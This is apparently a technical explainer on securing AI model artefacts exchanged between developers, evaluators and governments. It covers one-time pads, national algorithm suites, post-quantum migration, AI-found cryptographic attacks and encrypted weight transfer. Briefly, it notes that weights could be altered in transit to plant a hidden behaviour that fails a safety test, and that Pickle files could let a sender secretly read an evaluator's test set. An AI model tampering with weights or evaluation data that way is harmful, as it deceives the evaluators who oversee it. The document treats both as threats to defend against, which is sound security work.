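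Crypto Museum reports that the Soviet side insisted on making its own keys. Under the annex to the *Memorandum of Understanding regarding the establishment of a direct communications link* (1963), published in the United Nations' treaty series, each government prepared the key tapes for the messages it sent and gave the other side a copy for receiving them. Each could vouch for the randomness that protected its own messages but still relied on the other to guard the copy. Each also gave its rival a large sample of its random-number generator's output, so a cautious government would have used a different generator for its national keys.

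Under the delivery clause, tapes for the Soviet terminal were to go through the Soviet embassy in Washington, and tapes for the American terminal through the US embassy in Moscow. The embassies look swapped, but the official English and Russian texts and the French translation all agree. Read literally, the clause had the Americans hand their tapes to the Soviet embassy in Washington, and the Soviet side get them to Moscow. Crypto Museum describes the reverse, with each country's couriers taking its tapes to its own embassy abroad, which then delivered them to the local terminal. The governments may have done it that way in practice. The written version also makes some sense, because a recipient that takes custody at the start can't blame the maker's couriers for a leak on the journey.

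The hotline's first test message went out on 30 August 1963, according to the Arms Control Association's *Hotline Agreements* (2020). Crypto Museum says the link became operational on 13 July, but it also says a Soviet teleprinter was delivered to the Pentagon on 26 August, so 30 August is more likely.

In 1971 the two governments agreed to add satellite circuits and more terminals. The *Annex to the Agreement*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, kept one-time tape and the 1963 rules for supplying it, but made each side responsible for copying tapes for its extra terminals. Extra copies made it more likely that two terminals would use the same stretch of key, which is how the Soviet pads had failed in the 1940s. The annex also limited each side to one connected terminal at a time. This would have prevented reuse as long as the operators kept all their tapes in step.

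One-time tape does not seem to have slowed the link much. A short emergency message could reach Moscow within five minutes of the president's approval, according to the U.S. Department of Defense's *Communications Between the US and USSR in Time of Crisis* (1977). From March 1977 the two sides could also send pre-agreed codes. "ATOM 222" meant that missile warning systems had detected unidentified objects, and "ATOM 444" meant that a missile without a nuclear weapon had strayed, or might stray, beyond national territory. One-time tape alone would not have stopped an attacker who controlled the circuit from changing one code into the other. The operators were in hourly contact and would probably have noticed the change when the details followed, but anyone building a similar link today should add authentication tags.

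In 1980 the Siemens M-190, a compatible solid-state machine, replaced the valve-based ETCRRM. Four years later the governments agreed to add fax machines, which used up key much faster. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement To Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link*, microprocessors combined the fax signal with random data from floppy disks. At the agreed speed of 4,800 bits per second, a 360-kilobyte disk, a common size at the time, would have held about ten minutes of key. The United States was to supply both countries' disks until the Soviet Union could make its own, so the Soviet Union temporarily gave up the control over its keys that it had insisted on in 1963. The teleprinter link closed in 1988, and a secure e-mail system replaced the fax link in 2008.

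### Pad sizes for model artefacts

One-time tape suited the hotline because the messages were short, rare and extremely sensitive. Some AI files are similar, but others are far too large. The table shows how many of each a 1-terabyte drive of random key could encrypt, ignoring the small amount of extra key needed for authentication. The row for activations assumes a model with 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte values per layer for each token (a short piece of text).

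| Artefact | Assumed size | Number covered by 1 terabyte of pad |
|---|---|---|
| Hash of a weight file | 32 bytes | 31 billion |
| Evaluation report | 1 megabyte | 1 million |
| Text-based test set | 100 megabytes | 10,000 |
| Activations for 1,000 tokens | 3.3 gigabytes | 305 |
| Weights of a trillion-parameter model | 2 terabytes | Half of one |

At 100 reports a day, a million reports would take about 27 years to send. Two parties could meet once, each leave with a copy of the drive, and never need a courier again. They should reserve separate parts of the drive for each direction, so that they never both encrypt with the same bytes.

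One-time pads are much harder to justify for weights. A 2-terabyte file needs a 2-terabyte pad, and a courier who can deliver the pad safely could deliver the weights instead. Compressing the file first would shorten the pad, but probably not by enough to matter.

A one-time pad is more useful if it arrives in advance. A developer could give a government institute 2 terabytes of random data while the model was still in training. Anyone who stole a copy at that point would have only random data, and if the two sides discovered the theft, they could discard the pad. Months later, the developer could send the encrypted weights over an ordinary network in a few hours. The remaining danger is an undetected theft, because a thief with a copy of the pad and a recording of the transmission could decrypt the model.

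Making so much key is slow but feasible. A hardware generator that produces 100 megabits of random data per second would need about 44 hours to make 2 terabytes. Destroying the key after use may be harder. Paper tape burns easily, but a solid-state drive can keep old data in spare cells that normal overwriting does not reach. The parties would do better to store the key on many small drives and physically destroy each one once its key is used up than to erase the used part of a large drive.

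### Single-use keys are not pads

People sometimes call any key used only once a one-time key, but a single-use session key differs from a one-time pad. It is an ordinary short key, typically of 256 bits, for a cipher such as the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES). Destroying the key after use limits the damage from a later theft to whatever the thief has already obtained, but secrecy still depends on nobody finding a way to break the cipher. Shannon's perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible files, and 2²⁵⁶ keys are far too few for files of 16 trillion bits. A product that generates a long "pad" from a short seed has the same limitation.

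The short key is still the better choice for most exchanges. A 1-terabyte drive holds about 31 billion 256-bit keys, and each can protect a weight file as easily as a report. The parties can also deliver these keys in advance, with the same benefit if the drive is stolen before the keys are used.

A true one-time pad is worth the trouble when the messages are small and must stay secret for decades, and the parties can meet beforehand but cannot agree on a cipher. Notices between rival governments about a dangerous model, or about a suspected breach of an agreed limit, would fit. An evaluator reporting to a developer under contract has little reason to use one, because careless staff and insecure laptops are a much bigger risk to its results than a break in AES.

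### Quantum key distribution

Quantum key distribution (QKD) is an attempt to share keys without a courier. One party usually sends random bits encoded in the quantum states of very faint light pulses, through a fibre or from a satellite. Measuring the light disturbs it, so the parties can detect an eavesdropper by comparing a sample of their results. If there are few enough errors, they distil the rest into a shared secret key. When they use that key as a one-time pad, the secrecy depends on physics and well-built equipment instead of a hard mathematical problem.

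QKD does not establish who is at the other end, so the parties still need to arrange a way to authenticate each other beforehand, such as digital signatures or a one-time code based on a secret they already share. Key rates are also low and fall with distance. At 1 megabit per second, producing the pad for a 2-terabyte weight file would take about 185 days. Long fibre routes generally need relay stations that handle the key unencrypted, so the parties have to trust every station.

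Western security agencies have been reluctant to recommend quantum key distribution (QKD). The NSA advises against using it for US national security systems unless its limitations can be overcome, and describes quantum-resistant algorithms as cheaper and easier to maintain. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said in a 2020 white paper that it did not endorse QKD for any government or military use. In January 2024 the French, German, Dutch and Swedish agencies jointly concluded that QKD was suitable only for niche uses for the time being, and that the move to quantum-resistant algorithms should come first. China, by contrast, opened a 2,000-kilometre QKD line between Beijing and Shanghai in 2017, with 32 relay stations. An American and a Chinese party might therefore disagree about whether to consider QKD at all.

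## Which cryptographic systems can all parties approve today?

Parties that decide against a one-time pad need an approved system, meaning an algorithm or device that the responsible authority on each side has accepted for a stated use. In 1946 Britain and the United States gave each other a veto over the ciphers used on their shared links. The best algorithms are now public, but governments still approve different ones. In 2026 AI models also began finding new attacks on the mathematics behind some of these algorithms.

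### What approval covers

An authority usually starts with a published algorithm, specified precisely enough that independently written programs can work together. It then asks for evidence that a particular product implements the algorithm correctly. Finally, it decides what kind of data the product may protect.

In the United States, NIST writes the federal standards and runs the programmes that validate implementations. One programme checks that the code gives correct answers on test inputs. Another examines the whole cryptographic module, including how it stores and erases keys. *The 2027 Procurement Gate* quotes an estimate that validation took an average of 579 days in early 2024.

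A private developer can encrypt its own weights however it likes. Once the US government classifies the material, the network that carries it counts as a national security system, and the NSA decides which cryptography is acceptable. According to NSA's *The Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 and Quantum Computing FAQ* (2024), commercial products on these systems generally also need a separate evaluation. The NSA has not given general approval to threshold signatures, private set intersection (which finds the items two lists have in common without revealing the rest) or homomorphic encryption (which computes on encrypted data). These are some of the most useful tools for parties that distrust each other, but an agency must ask the NSA before using them on a classified network.

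### The American suite

The NSA's current list for commercial products is the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0 (CNSA 2.0), which has the same settings for every classification level.

| Purpose | Algorithm | Required setting |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting data | AES | 256-bit key |
| Sharing a secret key | ML-KEM | ML-KEM-1024 |
| Digital signatures | ML-DSA | ML-DSA-87 |
| Hashing | SHA-2 | SHA-384 or SHA-512 |
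| Signing software and firmware | LMS or XMSS (ML-DSA also allowed) | Any standard setting |
| Integrity checks inside hardware | SHA-3 | SHA3-384 or SHA3-512 |

ML-KEM and ML-DSA replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which a large enough quantum computer could break. The security of the two new systems depends on the difficulty of solving equations that contain small errors. Suppose the secret numbers are 3 and 5, and all arithmetic is modulo 17. Then 2 × 3 + 7 × 5 = 41, which leaves a remainder of 7, but the key owner adds an error of 1 and publishes 8. Without these errors, anyone could recover the secret numbers with school algebra. With hundreds of secret numbers and an unknown error in every equation, no known method is fast enough to recover them. This is called lattice cryptography because the problem is equivalent to finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid in hundreds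 of dimensions.

ML-KEM and ML-DSA use structured lattices, in which 256 numbers determine a 256 × 256 block of a matrix. That keeps the keys small and the arithmetic fast. In an unstructured lattice, every number is chosen independently, so the keys are much larger but an attacker has fewer patterns to exploit.

LMS and XMSS build signatures from hash functions alone. Each key pair contains a limited number of one-time signing keys, and using one twice can let an attacker forge signatures. The signer therefore has to keep a reliable count of the keys used, and NSA warns that restoring a backup must not reset that count. These signatures suit firmware, the low-level software built into a device, because manufacturers sign it rarely and often cannot change the checking code later.

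New acquisitions for national security systems must comply with CNSA 2.0 from 1 January 2027, unless the NSA has noted an exception. Owners have until the end of 2030 to phase out equipment that cannot run the suite, and its use becomes mandatory at the end of 2031. *CNSA 2.0 and New Security Requirements* (Stern, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the NSA expected no major revisions to the list of algorithms during the transition. An advisory of 2 December 2026 restated the same key-establishment and signature algorithms, according to iTnews (*NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*).

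Civilian agencies follow NIST's wider list. According to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*, their most important systems must use quantum-resistant key establishment by the end of 2030 and quantum-resistant signatures by the end of 2031, and most other systems must follow by 2035. CAISI belongs to a civilian agency, so its unclassified testing and the NSA's classified testing may fall under different rules.

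### British, European and Chinese lists

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends ML-KEM-768 and ML-DSA-65 for most purposes, each one parameter set below the American choice. It wants organisations to plan their migration by 2028, move their highest-priority systems by 2031 and finish by 2035, according to ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC*. It assesses products individually for the most sensitive government data.

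In the European Union, member states approve cryptography for their own secrets, and the Council of the EU keeps a list of products for EU classified information. The German and French agencies both accept ML-KEM but want it combined with an established method in a hybrid scheme. Germany also recommends FrodoKEM, which uses unstructured lattices, and Classic McEliece, which uses error-correcting codes, as more conservative choices. Cryptographers have studied such codes for this purpose since 1978.

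China's Cryptography Law, in force since 2020, divides cryptography into three classes. "Core" and "common" cryptography protect state secrets, and the government does not publish those algorithms. "Commercial" cryptography covers everything else and includes published national standards. In February 2025, a Chinese standards institute invited proposals worldwide for new quantum-resistant commercial algorithms.

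| | US national security systems | Britain, most uses | Germany | China, commercial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | AES-256 | AES | AES | SM4 (128-bit key) |
| Key agreement | ML-KEM-1024 | ML-KEM-768 | ML-KEM, FrodoKEM or Classic McEliece, in a hybrid | SM2 |
| Signatures | ML-DSA-87 | ML-DSA-65 | ML-DSA in a hybrid, or hash-based | SM2 |
| Hashing | SHA-384 or SHA-512 | SHA-2 | SHA-2 or SHA-3 | SM3 |

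American, British and German parties can all use AES-256, ML-KEM-1024 and ML-DSA-87, but they still have to settle whether ML-KEM should be used alone. The American and Chinese columns have no entries in common. China's SM2 is an elliptic-curve method that a quantum computer could break.

When two parties' lists of approved algorithms do not overlap, one authority can grant a waiver for the other's algorithm, though a rival state is unlikely to do so for anything important. The parties can instead adopt a separate system for that one link, as Washington and Moscow did with one-time tape. Or they can combine both sides' algorithms, so that neither has to rely on the other's choice.

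### Recorded files and Mosca's inequality

An eavesdropper can store encrypted traffic now and decrypt it when a better attack becomes available. Security agencies call this "harvest now, decrypt later", and CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that the NSA says adversaries are already doing it. A spy who wanted a model would record the encrypted weights along with the public-key message that delivered the data key. If the parties had used RSA or elliptic curves, a quantum computer could later recover the data key from that message. The spy could then decrypt the weights without having to break AES-256, against which quantum computers are much less effective.

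The Canadian mathematician Michele Mosca reduced the resulting planning problem to a simple inequality. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years needed to replace the vulnerable system, and Z the years until somebody can break it. The parties are safe only if

X + Y < Z

If the old system stays in use until year Y and files must stay secret for X years, the last file sent under it must stay secret until year X + Y. If the attack becomes possible before then, anyone who recorded the encrypted file can read it.

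Nobody knows Z. By April 2026 Google had revised its estimate to within three years, while other predictions ran to decades, according to ITPro's *A 'perfect storm'*. Estimates of the size of quantum computer needed have fallen quickly, from 20 million physical qubits (its basic units) in 2021 to under 500,000 in March 2026, and to roughly 10,000 for one design that uses neutral atoms, according to Crypto Valley Journal's *Trump sets US agencies a deadline for post-quantum migration*.

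The table assumes that weights lose most of their commercial value in two years, that a test set describing how to make a weapon stays dangerous for 20 years, and that migrating either exchange would take two years.

| Artefact | X | Y | X + Y | If Z = 3 | If Z = 10 | If Z = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 2 | 4 | Exposed | Safe | Safe |
| Hazardous test set | 20 | 2 | 22 | Exposed | Exposed | Safe |

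The two-year secrecy period for weights is probably too short for a model without safeguards, which could still help an attacker long after competitors had lost interest in it. With X = 10, those weights would also be exposed if Z were 10. Faster migration barely helps the test set, because any copy already sent under RSA still needs 20 years of secrecy.

Parties starting a new exchange are in a better position because they can refuse to send anything until quantum-resistant key agreement is working. They could also deliver ordinary 256-bit keys by courier, which leaves no public-key message to attack. For data that must stay secret for a long time, NSA prefers pre-shared keys over unvalidated quantum-resistant public-key products.

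Signatures are harder to migrate gradually than encryption. An encrypted link is safe once both ends have switched, so if 99% of devices have switched, about 98% of links between random pairs are safe (0.99 × 0.99). But Stern points out that an attacker can impersonate any of the remaining 1% to every other device on the network. Even with strong encryption, a developer that still accepts old RSA credentials from one evaluator could send an artefact to an impostor.

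### The attack on HAWK

A mathematical discovery could break a cipher on ordinary hardware before quantum computers arrive, though Mosca's Z is usually taken to mean their arrival. On 28 July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review and was in the third round of a NIST competition. Claude Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who was not a lattice specialist, found the attack in about 60 hours at a cost of roughly $100,000.

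The model discovered a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier work had proved that such a symmetry would permit an attack but had not shown whether one could be found efficiently. The expected work to recover a key at the smallest size, HAWK-256, fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, and Anthropic released code that runs the attack. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates for the larger sizes fell from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for HAWK-512 and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for HAWK-1024. Attacks on both larger sizes remain infeasible, but restoring the original security would require keys twice as long, and small size had been one of HAWK's attractions. Its designers withdrew it the next day.

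Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack does not carry over to ML-KEM or ML-DSA. But it shows that two years of human review can miss a serious weakness that an AI model finds in days. Anthropic told HAWK's designers of the attack in June, about a month before publication. A less scrupulous discoverer could have kept quiet and waited until people were using the scheme.

Mythos Preview also improved an attack on AES-128 by a factor of 200 to 800, but only on a version weakened from ten rounds of scrambling to seven. The attack is useless in practice because the victim would have to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ messages chosen by the attacker. The AES-256 cipher in the NSA's suite has 14 rounds.

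### The November lattice results

On 30 November Anthropic published four lattice cryptography papers by an internal Claude model, with machine-checked proofs. The main paper gives a quantum algorithm that solves certain structured-lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, including variants of the problem underlying ML-KEM and ML-DSA.

Quasi-polynomial time grows much more slowly than exponential time as a problem gets larger, but a quasi-polynomial attack can still be slower than an exponential one at the sizes people use. As a hypothetical example, an old attack might take 2ⁿ steps and a new one 2 to the power (log₂ n)³. At n = 256, the old attack needs 2²⁵⁶ steps and the new one needs 2⁵¹², so the new attack is far slower. The two are about equal at n = 1,000, and at n = 4,096 the new attack is far faster, needing 2¹⁷²⁸ steps compared with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

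The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 cryptographers, found that the new attack algorithm would require more resources than the best known attacks, which are themselves impractical. IT-Administrator's *Anthropic rüttelt an Post-Quanten-Kryptografie* (2026) reports that even with 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, the attack would fall well short of breaking ML-KEM-512 or ML-DSA-44, the smallest versions of the two standards. The attack gains most when designers enlarge each structured block, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep the block size at 256 and add more blocks to increase security.

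The panel therefore concluded that the standards are not broken and that migration should continue, because far smaller quantum computers could break RSA and elliptic curves. One panel member, Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, helped design both standards and so had an interest in the outcome. But the NCSC and NIST reached the same view, and Anthropic had tried and failed to turn the result into a practical attack.

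The long-term outlook is less reassuring. The panel expects researchers to improve the attack soon. IT-Administrator also reports separate recent attacks on structured lattices that run on ordinary computers in slightly less than exponential time. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Tech Giants Back Government Push For Quantum-Safe Security* (2026), Anthropic says it still considers ML-KEM and ML-DSA two of the strongest public-key algorithms available, but that the results lower its long-term confidence in structured lattices. The other three papers raised its confidence in unstructured lattices. That makes Germany's support for FrodoKEM look more prudent than it did a year ago.

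The panel recommended using the highest security level each application can support, combining algorithms with different mathematical foundations, and building systems so that any single algorithm can be replaced quickly. It also asked NIST to standardise more varied designs. NIST has already chosen HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for ML-KEM. However, the NSA said in 2024 that it had no plans to add further quantum-resistant standards to its suite. ML-KEM and ML-DSA belong to the same mathematical family, so one breakthrough against that family could weaken both key agreement and signatures on American classified systems.

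### The official calls for a faster switch

On 2 December the NSA, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House's cyber director said that recent discoveries by AI companies had implications for cryptography now in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat. The Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that several unnamed companies had privately given the government the details. The NCSC said the warning was about "certain forms of cryptographic systems currently in use", and told organisations to keep to its existing dates.

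In its advisory of the same day, the NSA told owners of national security systems to list where they use cryptography, replace old certificates and isolate equipment they cannot upgrade. It also recommended moving web connections to version 1.3 of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol that encrypts them, and said this often requires only a change of settings. An evaluator who tests a model only through queries probably relies on TLS.

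On 3 December, NIST reaffirmed its confidence in its quantum-resistant standards and promised a faster timetable for retiring the older algorithms, but gave no new dates, according to Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography*. It had previously proposed a cut-off of 2035.

The discoveries are unpublished, so the US government and a few companies may know that some systems are weaker than they look. Allied negotiators in 1949 had the same problem with ciphers. A foreign government now has good reason to refuse a new link protected only by RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography.

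### One key from two secrets

A hybrid protects the parties if one of its methods turns out to be insecure. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested a hybrid of X25519, a standard elliptic-curve method, and a quantum-resistant candidate called SIKE. Three years later researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on an ordinary computer, but X25519 still protected the traffic recorded during the trial.

A developer sending an artefact to an evaluator could set one up as follows.

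1. The evaluator creates a key pair for each of two methods, and the developer checks that both public keys are genuine.
2. The developer runs both methods and sends the two ciphertexts, so that the two sides share two independent secrets, S₁ and S₂.
3. Both sides compute K = H(S₁ ‖ S₂ ‖ T), where H is a key-derivation function built from a hash and ‖ means joining the data end to end. T is a record of the exchange, including the algorithms' names, the public keys and the ciphertexts.
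4. The developer uses K as the wrapping key for the data key.

An attacker who breaks only one of the two methods learns its secret, S₁ or S₂, but still has 2²⁵⁶ possible values of the other to try. Including T stops this attacker from swapping the broken method's ciphertext and learning something from how the evaluator's software reacts. The parties still have to trust the hash function and the cipher that uses K.

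The choice of methods matters, because two methods may fail for the same reason.

| Source of the key | After a quantum computer arrives | After someone breaks ML-KEM | After both |
|---|---|---|---|
| X25519 alone | Exposed | Safe | Exposed |
| ML-KEM alone | Safe | Exposed | Exposed |
| X25519 and ML-KEM | Safe | Safe | Exposed |
| ML-KEM and Classic McEliece | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| ML-KEM and a secret delivered by courier | Safe | Safe | Safe |

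Rivals can each choose a method for establishing keys and combine the resulting secrets, so neither has to trust the other's method. An American party might choose ML-KEM-1024, and a Chinese party could choose Classic McEliece or, once China has one, a quantum-resistant national standard. NIST's rules on deriving keys allow a validated product to add a secret from an unapproved method to one from an approved method, so the product can keep its validation when it includes the foreign method.

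If the rivals also disagree about ciphers and hashes, they would do better to encrypt the file twice, with separately established keys. One layer could use AES-256 and the other SM4, with each cipher generating a long random-looking stream from its key. The ciphertext is C = M ⊕ A ⊕ B, where M is the file and A and B are the two streams. An eavesdropper who can predict only one stream learns nothing useful about M. Each side should write its own software for the other's published algorithm, because a program supplied by a rival could copy the file before encrypting it.

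### The case against hybrids

The size of a key exchange matters on the web, where billions of short connections each need a key, but it is negligible for large weight files. An ML-KEM-768 exchange takes 2,272 bytes, compared with 64 for X25519 (Patton and Schwabe, 2025, *Prepping for post-quantum*). Classic McEliece's public keys are much larger, at about a megabyte for the higher security levels, but even one of these adds less than one part in a million to a 2-terabyte weight file.

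The NSA's better objection is that hybrids make systems more complicated. Both parties have to support the same algorithms and the same way of combining them, programmers have more errors to handle, and everyone has to migrate again when they drop the older method. Security products fail more often through faulty implementation or configuration than through broken mathematics, so effort spent on a second algorithm may leave a system weaker. The NSA does not require hybrids on national security systems and generally tells system owners not to use them.

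The NSA does make exceptions. One common protocol for private networks cannot carry ML-KEM-1024's large public key in its opening message, so the NSA accepts a smaller, older key exchange followed by ML-KEM. Its December advisory also pointed to hybrid key exchange for TLS 1.3. A German developer and an American agency could therefore probably agree on a hybrid, at least for a network connection.

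The complexity argument against hybrids is weaker for file exchanges than for the internet. Two known parties can write a single combination of algorithms into their agreement, so their machines don't have to negotiate one, and test it thoroughly before sending anything. A hybrid still needs competent programmers, and an evaluator with a dozen staff should use a well-reviewed library instead of writing its own. For routine queries, ML-KEM alone is probably enough. If a test set must stay secret for 20 years, ML-KEM alone would have to withstand 20 years of attacks by increasingly capable AI models, so a second method is well worth the extra code.

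## How is a model's weight file encrypted, delivered and accounted for?

Suppose a developer needs to send an evaluator the weights of a trillion-parameter model, about 2 terabytes, and they have agreed to encrypt the file with AES-256 and protect its key with ML-KEM-1024. The procedure below uses standard components. Most of its steps guard against mistakes and impostors, since nobody is likely to break AES.

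### One transfer, step by step

1. The evaluator's HSM creates an ML-KEM key pair, and the evaluator sends the developer the public key. Both sides hash it and compare the hashes through a second channel. Otherwise an intruder in the evaluator's e-mail could substitute another public key and receive everything. The evaluator checks the developer's signature key in the same way.
2. The developer's HSM generates a random 256-bit data key. A server with a faulty random-number generator might produce a key that an attacker could guess.
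3. The developer splits the file into chunks and encrypts each with authenticated encryption. Anyone who steals the chunks can't read them, and the evaluator will detect any changes.
4. The developer wraps the data key for the evaluator's public key. Only the evaluator's HSM can unwrap it, so whoever carries the key cannot use it.
5. The developer signs a manifest, which lists the chunks and their hashes. Without one, the evaluator might accept an incomplete file or an older model.
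6. The developer sends the chunks by one route and the wrapped key by another, and holds back the key until the evaluator confirms that every chunk has arrived. If something goes wrong before then, the developer can cancel the transfer.
7. The evaluator checks the signature, decrypts the chunks and compares the result with the hash of the original weights. It then returns a signed receipt, so that it cannot later deny having the file.
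8. Both sides destroy the keys they no longer need. An intruder who found an old data key could decrypt any recording of the transfer.

A phone call is a weaker second channel for step 1 than it used to be, because software can now imitate a familiar voice. Exchanging printed hashes in person when signing the contract is safer. The first 32 hexadecimal characters are enough, since an attacker would need about 2¹²⁸ attempts to find another key whose hash matched them.

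*Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024), guidance from the NSA and allied agencies, recommends encrypting stored weights and keeping the keys in an HSM. However, most HSMs are far too slow to encrypt 2 terabytes, so the HSM usually releases the data key to a server, which keeps it in memory until it has encrypted the last chunk. This adds little risk, because the same server holds the unencrypted weights and an intruder there would not need the key.

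Each recipient should have its own data key. If the developer sent the same encrypted file to a second evaluator and wrapped the same data key again, a leak of the key at either evaluator would expose both copies. Encrypting the file with a new key takes less than an hour on a decent server.

### Chunk sizes and nonces

The usual authenticated mode for AES is Galois/Counter Mode (GCM), specified in NIST's *Recommendation for Block Cipher Modes of Operation* (Dworkin, 2007). The software appends a 32-bit counter to a nonce, a number it must never use twice with the same key. It encrypts the result with AES to get 16 random-looking bytes and XORs them with the first 16 bytes of the file. It then adds one to the counter and repeats this for the next 16 bytes.

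The counter has 2³² possible values, and GCM sets two of them aside. One encryption can therefore cover at most

(2³² − 2) × 16 = 68,719,476,704 bytes

which is 32 bytes short of 64 gibibytes (GiB). If the software carried on, the counter would start again and the same random-looking bytes would encrypt two parts of the file. A 2-terabyte file needs at least 30 chunks, since 2 × 10¹² divided by this limit is 29.1.

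Smaller chunks are more convenient because the evaluator should not use any decrypted data until it has checked the tag for the whole chunk, and it has to fetch a damaged chunk again. With 1-GiB chunks, the file splits into 1,863 chunks, and resending one takes about nine seconds at one gigabit per second, compared with more than nine minutes for a 64-GiB chunk. The nonces and tags for all the 1-GiB chunks add only 52 kilobytes.

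GCM computes its tag in much the same way as the one-time authentication code for long messages. If the blocks of a chunk are x₁ to xₘ, the tag is

t = b ⊕ x₁Hᵐ ⊕ x₂Hᵐ⁻¹ ⊕ … ⊕ xₘH

where the multiplication follows special rules for 128-bit blocks. H is a secret number that stays the same for as long as the key does, and b is a secret number that depends on the nonce. A forger's chance of success is about m in 2¹²⁸, or 1 in 2¹⁰² for a 1-GiB chunk with a full-length tag.

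If the sender repeats a nonce, both protections fail. The two chunks encrypted with it become as exposed as messages encrypted with a reused pad. XORing their tags removes b and leaves an equation whose only unknown is H. An attacker who solves it can forge tags for altered chunks. Dworkin describes the rule against repeating nonces as almost as important as keeping the key secret.

The developer can follow the rule by using each chunk's number as its nonce. The main danger is a restart. Suppose the server crashes after chunk 900, an engineer corrects an error in the weight file, and the software restarts at chunk 1 with the old data key. The new chunks will reuse the old nonces with different data. Dworkin requires validated equipment to prevent repeats after a power cut. For a single file, generating a new data key and starting again after any interruption is simpler.

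Software can also choose nonces at random. The chance of a repeat among q random 96-bit nonces is about q²/2⁹⁷, or about 2 in 10²³ for 1,863 chunks. Dworkin limits each key to 2³² encryptions with random nonces, which keeps the chance of a repeat below 1 in 2³². One key could encrypt about 2.3 million transfers of this size within that limit.

Busy cloud services do reach the limit on how much one key can safely encrypt. Participants at two workshops called the need for frequent new keys a significant problem, according to NIST's *Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2025). Amazon Web Services avoids the problem in its key-management service by deriving a fresh key for each encryption from a long-lived key and a 128-bit random number.

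In its *Comments on NIST SP 800-38D* (2025), Ericsson goes further and asks NIST to forbid random nonces under a fixed key. It argues that people worry too much about the total amount of data encrypted under one key and too little about repeated nonces. France's security agency allows 2⁵⁹ blocks per key, enough for 4.6 million copies of this weight file. Ericsson calculates that an attacker could learn at most 0.0007 bits from that much data, whereas a single repeated nonce can expose long stretches of plaintext. A developer that numbers its chunks and uses a new key for every transfer does not need to decide which risk matters more.

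NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) says that its revision of the standard will drop tags shorter than 96 bits. It also proposes a wider version of GCM with a 64-bit counter, which could encrypt a whole weight file in one operation. NIST had not written a draft when it asked for comments in June, so parties making an agreement now should plan for the 64-GiB limit.

An attacker can also omit or reorder chunks without changing any of them. GCM can authenticate extra data that it does not encrypt, so the developer should include in that data, for each chunk, the file's identifier, the chunk's number and the total number of chunks. A misplaced chunk will then fail authentication.

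### Signatures and altered weights

A GCM tag can't settle a dispute between the developer and the evaluator, because both know the data key and either could have computed the tag. Only the developer can sign the manifest, which should name the model version and the recipient, and give the hash of every encrypted chunk and of the complete unencrypted file. With SHA-384, the hashes of 1,863 chunks take up 89 kilobytes, and one signature covers them all. A courier or storage company can use the manifest to check the encrypted chunks without the key.

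The signed hash of the unencrypted file also shows which file the sender meant, which GCM alone does not guarantee. With GCM, a dishonest sender can build one encrypted file that decrypts without an error under two different keys, giving two different results. Without the hash, the sender could respond to a dispute about what the evaluator tested by producing the second key and claiming to have sent the other file.

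If someone alters the weights in transit, for example to plant a hidden behaviour that makes the model fail a safety test, the hashes will not match. The evaluator will know the file has changed, but not what the change does.

A valid signature doesn't prove that customers will get the same model. Developers often convert weights to a more compact number format before running a model at scale, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. The developer should sign a hash for each converted version too. If the conversion software always gives the same output for the same input, the evaluator can run it on the original weights and check that the result matches the developer's converted version.

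Loading a weight file can also put the evaluator's own computers at risk. Older weight files for PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, use the Pickle format, which can run arbitrary code when someone loads the file. A developer could use this to read the evaluator's secret test set, and the developer's signature on the file would still be valid. The newer Safetensors format contains only numbers and a description of how they are arranged, so an evaluator should require it or a similar format.

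### Encryption inside the weight file

Safetensors has no built-in encryption. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) adds it without changing the basic layout, so existing software can still locate data in the file. A model's weights are stored as tables of numbers called tensors, usually several hundred of them. CryptoTensors encrypts each tensor with its own data key, then wraps the data keys with one master key. The file's header holds the wrapped keys, along with rules about who may decrypt the model and on what kind of machine. A signature makes any changes to the header detectable.

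The software decrypts a tensor only when a program requests it, so a user who needs only part of a model does not have to decrypt the rest. Zhu and colleagues tested the design on six Qwen3 models, the largest of which has 32 billion parameters and takes up 61 GiB. The table gives results for three of them with vLLM, a common program for running language models.

| Model | Loading time, unencrypted | Loading time, encrypted | Added file size |
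|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.3 seconds | 2.1 seconds | 76 kilobytes |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.7 seconds | 27.1 seconds | 99 kilobytes |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6 seconds | 111.9 seconds | 178 kilobytes |

Once loaded, the encrypted models produced text within about 3% of the normal speed. Saving an encrypted model took roughly 60% longer on average than saving an unencrypted one. If loading time grew in proportion to size, an encrypted 2-terabyte model would take almost an hour to load, compared with four minutes unencrypted. That would annoy an evaluator who restarted the model several times a day, but it should be possible to make loading much faster. When the team timed loading one 300-mebibyte tensor, decryption took 0.06 of the 0.41 seconds, and the software spent most of the rest copying data in memory.

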